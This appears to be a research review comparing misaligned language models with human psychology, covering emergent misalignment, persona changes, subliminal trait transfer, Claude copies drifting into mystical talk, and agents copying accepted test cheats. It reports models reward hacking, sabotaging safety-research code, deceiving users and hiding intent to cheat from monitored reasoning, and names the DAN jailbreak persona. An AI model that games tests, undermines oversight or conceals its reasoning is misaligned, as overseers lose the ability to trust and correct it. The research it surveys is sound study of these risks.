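Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, compared harmful models directly with people. They measured narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) in 318 people, along with empathy, moral judgement and lying. They then trained seven models on the most extreme answers to questionnaires about the first three traits. Each training set had only 36 to about 140 items. The table compares the original models with those trained on all three traits.

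| Measure | Original models | "Dark" models |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism (1 to 5) | 2.73 | 3.99 |
| Narcissism (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.76 |
| Psychopathy (1 to 5) | 2.16 | 3.57 |
| Harmful acts endorsed, no moral justification | 22.3% | 44.3% |
| Harmful acts endorsed, for a greater good | 49.6% | 71.9% |
| Selfish lies told, out of three chances | 1.03 | 1.44 |

The trait scores come from a questionnaire that shares no items with the training data, so the models did more than memorise answers. Some of the changes also matched human patterns. For example, models trained to be narcissistic scored higher on recognising other people's feelings, as narcissistic people did.

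The match was weaker for the individual traits. Models trained on psychopathy or narcissism still scored highest on Machiavellianism, so the training mostly made models darker in general rather than producing three distinct human types. It also made the models less alike, with a standard deviation in Machiavellianism scores of 0.75 for those trained on that trait, compared with 0.29 for the original models. Lulla and colleagues compare how the traits relate to one another. To tell whether the dark models are within the human range, they would also need to count how many of the 318 people had equally extreme profiles.

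### Behaviour that does not fit a villain

If harmful training only selected a different character, the model should still play other characters as well as before. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, tested this by having models answer a questionnaire about moral values as 100 different personas, ten times each. GPT-4o chose an end of the scale in 19 percent of its answers before training, 48 percent after training on secure code, and 73 percent after training on insecure code. On a Big Five inventory, the corresponding figures were 30, 27, and 60 percent.

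This made the simulated population both more varied and less humanlike. Across four model families, the spread between personas' average answers rose by 70 percent. But each persona also became less consistent from one run to the next, and in the one model whose activations Costa and Vicente examined, the personas differed along fewer dimensions. Training on secure code caused most of the inconsistency too, so much of it came from extra training of any kind. The moral profiles are harder to explain by a change of character. A model told to play a toxic person gave low ratings to care and fairness, while most models trained on insecure code rated nearly everything highly.

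Harmful models also differ in how they describe themselves. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained one Qwen model on six kinds of harmful data. After training on bad medical, financial or sports advice, the model described itself as more like a misaligned AI than an aligned one in 96 to 100 percent of trials. After training on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice, it always chose the aligned description, although for 65 to 97 percent of the test questions, at least one of its ten answers was harmful. When the insecure-code model was shown one of its own very harmful answers next to an alternative, it picked its own as the more likely one only 14 percent of the time. It is unclear whether this mismatch between behavior and self-description falls outside the human range, because many people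 who do harm think of themselves as decent.

The situations in which models misbehave provide better evidence. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far test prompts lay from the harmful training data in the original model's activations. The trained model's answers tended to be more harmful when prompts were closer to that data. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. This figure makes the relationship look stronger than it is, because Li and colleagues averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer with the best result. They also found an average correlation of −0.08 in models that were only told to be evil, and conclude that harmful training does not install a general evil persona. But the −0.08 is an average of results that range from −0.66 in one model to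 +0.69 in another, so it is weaker evidence than it seems.

The effect of topic is not surprising, since people also behave worse in some situations than in others, but the effect of format is stranger. Li and colleagues roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers by presenting the same content as code instead of advice. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. Even when 90 percent of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4 percent of the model's answers to standard questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 25 percent when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string.

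Such hidden effects are hard to remove. It is hard to think of a person who is kind in ordinary prose but malicious whenever they have to answer in Python, yet models can keep this kind of split after further training. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, and it then behaved well on their tests. But Dubiński and colleagues still found misaligned answers to prompts with code-related cues after training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour.

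Other small details of the training data also matter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the length of the example answers explained much of an apparently rapid recovery from misalignment. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 20 percent or up to 60 percent, depending on which 5 percent of the harmful examples the researchers used. Vetter and colleagues found that training on human-written stories about villains did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on questions and answers that a model wrote from the same material did. Most of what harmful models write is within the range of human writing, but the causes often have no human parallel.

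### Rewards for results

Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, for giving inaccurate advice or writing insecure code. The model became broadly misaligned, even though a reward score contains much less information than an example answer. In its reasoning, it sometimes named a new character, such as a "bad boy persona" or DAN ("Do Anything Now"), which users invented to get around ChatGPT's rules. This suggests that the rewards made the model adopt a character it had already learned from text.

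Developers do not normally reward bad advice on purpose, but they may accidentally reward cheating. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by rewriting the test its program is supposed to pass. Wang and colleagues also studied a model that had learned to cheat on real coding problems. It scored 0 percent on their test of broad misalignment, but it deceived users and undermined oversight more often than before it learned to cheat.

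*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports broader effects. Anthropic's researchers first gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on tasks from Anthropic's real training, which made cheating more likely. After the model learned to cheat, it also sabotaged code for safety research. Later training on human preferences left the misalignment in place in some contexts, as Dubiński and colleagues note.

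Cheating for a reward is very human, so these results suggest a move within the human range. They are reasonably strong evidence that the models' disposition changed, because the cheating carried over to tasks that the training did not reward. But the two laboratories disagree about how far it carries over, and neither compared its models with people who had got away with cheating.

The language of models' reasoning has changed more visibly. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning. DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero from a base model by rewarding correct answers, without giving it example answers. Later that year, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published reasoning in which OpenAI's o3 used words such as "watchers" and "disclaim" in odd, repetitive ways.

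The formula for reward training shows how text that people almost never write can become common. Suppose a strange phrase appears once in a million answers and raises the chance of success by one percentage point. If the penalty weight β is 0.001, training multiplies the odds of the phrase by exp(0.01 / 0.001), or about 22,000, so the phrase appears in about 2 percent of answers. If β is half as large, the phrase appears in more than 99 percent. Training that only imitates human text would keep the phrase rare.

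Strange reasoning text is weak evidence of strange dispositions. People's notes to themselves can be unreadable to others, and bilingual people often switch languages. A model whose reasoning looks odd can also give ordinary final answers. The main problem is that researchers may no longer be able to tell from the reasoning what a model is doing. OpenAI's Baker, Huizinga and colleagues made this problem worse in a 2025 experiment by penalising reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. When this training was strong, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

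### Traits hidden in numbers

Models increasingly learn from text that other models wrote, and that text can pass on traits that no reader would notice in it. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) demonstrated this. The researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved an animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything but numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student then named the teacher's favorite animal more often. The effect generally required the two models to share a base model, which suggests that the numbers contain no generally readable message.

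The effect has proved fragile in later tests. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with open models. LoRA leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters, which takes less compute than training the whole model. The effect was strongest when the number of added parameters was moderate, and it disappeared when the researchers trained the whole model.

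The result also depended on the opening instruction, which was either empty or told the student it was Qwen or ChatGPT. The table shows how often a Qwen student mentioned wolves when asked about its favorite animal, using the best size of addition for each case. Before training, the student mentioned them 8.9 percent of the time.

| Instruction during training | Tested as Qwen | Tested as ChatGPT | Tested with no instruction |
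|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen" | 50.4% | 19.9% | 13.1% |
| "You are ChatGPT" | 1.0% | 97.9% | 13.3% |
| None | 2.6% | 19.1% | 19.9% |

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unreliable way for traits to spread. Their explanation may not cover the strongest original results, which came from OpenAI's models, because OpenAI does not reveal how its training service works. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also cites other work to say that the effect appears brittle.

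Models can pick up traits from rewards as well as from example answers. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used a judge model with a hidden trait to score a student model's attempts. The student learned the trait from how the judge ranked those attempts, although it never saw any text by the judge. When Kim and Choi removed the difference in rewards between judges, the student no longer learned the trait.

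A fondness for wolves can spread between language models through random numbers, and a model can lose it when it is called Qwen instead of ChatGPT. Fondness for wolves is a normal human trait, but people don't acquire or lose it in these ways. If developers trained many related models on one model's output, hidden traits could also make those models more alike. This would only happen within a model family, because the models need a shared base.

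### Copies in conversation

When two copies of a model talk, each receives text with the same leanings as its own. Anthropic described such conversations in its May 2025 system card, or testing report, for Claude Opus 4. When given no task, the copies began discussing consciousness or their own existence in 90 to 100 percent of conversations. Within 30 turns, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji or nearly empty messages. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, meaning one that conversations tend to end up in from many starting points.

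A small shared leaning can cause such a drift. Suppose each reply takes a conversation 10 percent further from its starting topic. After 30 replies, the distance has grown by a factor of 1.1³⁰, or about 17. If every second reply instead came from someone who brought the conversation back by 10 percent, the factor would be (1.1 × 0.9)¹⁵, or about 0.86, and the conversation would stay close to where it began.

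People also write mystical prose, and groups of like-minded people tend to become more extreme as they talk. Lu and colleagues got similar mystical prose from two open models by steering them far from the Assistant persona, so the drift may be a change of character. But it seems unusual that nearly every conversation went the same way. Anthropic had no human comparison, but pairs of strangers would surely choose more varied subjects.

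### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how agents with a task behave when they can see one another's work. The 17 preregistered experiments involved 20,111 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. Agents could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

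When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94 percent of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. The table shows how three models responded to different numbers of accepted cheats.

| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
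|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Luna's 44 percent cheating rate without any example probably reflects the statement in the team instructions that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. That statement seems to have served as permission to cheat. When Vaid gave it to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated.

The record also shows agents how to cheat. To separate this effect from that of permission, Vaid changed only the label on a cheat. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labeled "rejected", but more copied it when it was labeled "accepted". When the record added that auditors had later withdrawn their approval, the share of agents copying the cheat fell from 96 to 68 percent. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions and rejected nearly every cheat, 34 percent of the agents who then saw a cheat still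 cheated.

In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw unlabelled work from six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so how much cheating spreads depends a lot on the task.

Vaid uses research on human conformity to explain the results but collected no human data. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judged which of three lines matched another after hearing actors all give the same wrong answer. Kees Keizer and colleagues reported in 2008 that passers-by were more likely to steal an envelope containing money from a mailbox when the mailbox was covered in graffiti. The odds ratio in the table is the odds of the behaviour with social influence divided by the odds without it.

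| Experiment | Without influence | With influence | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asch: wrong answers about lines | under 1% | 37% | over 58 |
| Keizer: stealing the envelope | 13% | 27% | 2.5 |
| Vaid: cheating on the test | 4% | 94% | 376 |

Vaid's own estimate, from ten comparisons, is an odds ratio of 119, which is far above Keizer's result but only about twice the minimum for Asch's. The strength of the influence is therefore not clearly outside the human range. The tasks are too different for a closer comparison. For instance, an agent that cheated passed its test, while Asch's participants gained nothing by agreeing.

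Dissent had a similar effect in both settings. When one of Asch's actors told the truth, people gave about a quarter as many wrong answers. In one of Vaid's experiments, a warning from an honest agent reduced the number that cheated from 61 of 80 to 12, about a fifth as many. But when the record had already marked a cheat as accepted, 82 percent still cheated after a warning.

The models differ most clearly from people in how little their copies vary. About a quarter of Asch's participants never gave in to the group, whereas almost all copies of Luna behaved alike. Claude Opus 5.5 was also uniform, but it did the opposite, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In a population with equal numbers of Luna and Claude agents working alone, 7 percent of the Luna agents and none of the Claude agents would cheat, and the choice of model would explain about 4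 percent of the variance in cheating. If every agent saw one accepted cheat, 96 percent of the Luna agents and still none of the Claude agents would cheat, and the choice of model would explain 92 percent of the variance. Contact between agents can therefore make two models behave much more differently from each other while the copies of each model stay nearly identical.

None of this changed the models' parameters. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents cheated again on a new problem after seeing a cheat accepted, compared with 32 percent of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. The cheating was mostly a response to the immediate situation, as conformity often is in people, rather than a lasting change in disposition.

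### Learning without human text

A program that learns a game by playing against itself can become both stronger and less humanlike than one trained on human games. In 2017, Google DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go and no human games. Within days it was beating earlier versions that had learned partly from human play. DeepMind also trained a similar network to imitate human experts. That network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but lost to it.

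Even these programs still have some things in common with people. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues reported in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) that AlphaZero, a related program, had developed internal counterparts of human chess concepts, such as king safety. Any strong player must track these things, so the game can lead people and machines to the same ideas. But recorded human games began with a few popular openings and became more varied over the centuries, while AlphaZero tried many openings early in its training and later settled on a few.

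AlphaZero can't take a personality questionnaire, and winning at chess requires no particular attitude to other people. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about what values a self-taught system would have if its task involved people. The closest case among language models is R1-Zero, which learned to reason from rewards without example answers. But it started from a base model trained on human text, and the most obvious oddity DeepSeek reported was that it switched between human languages.
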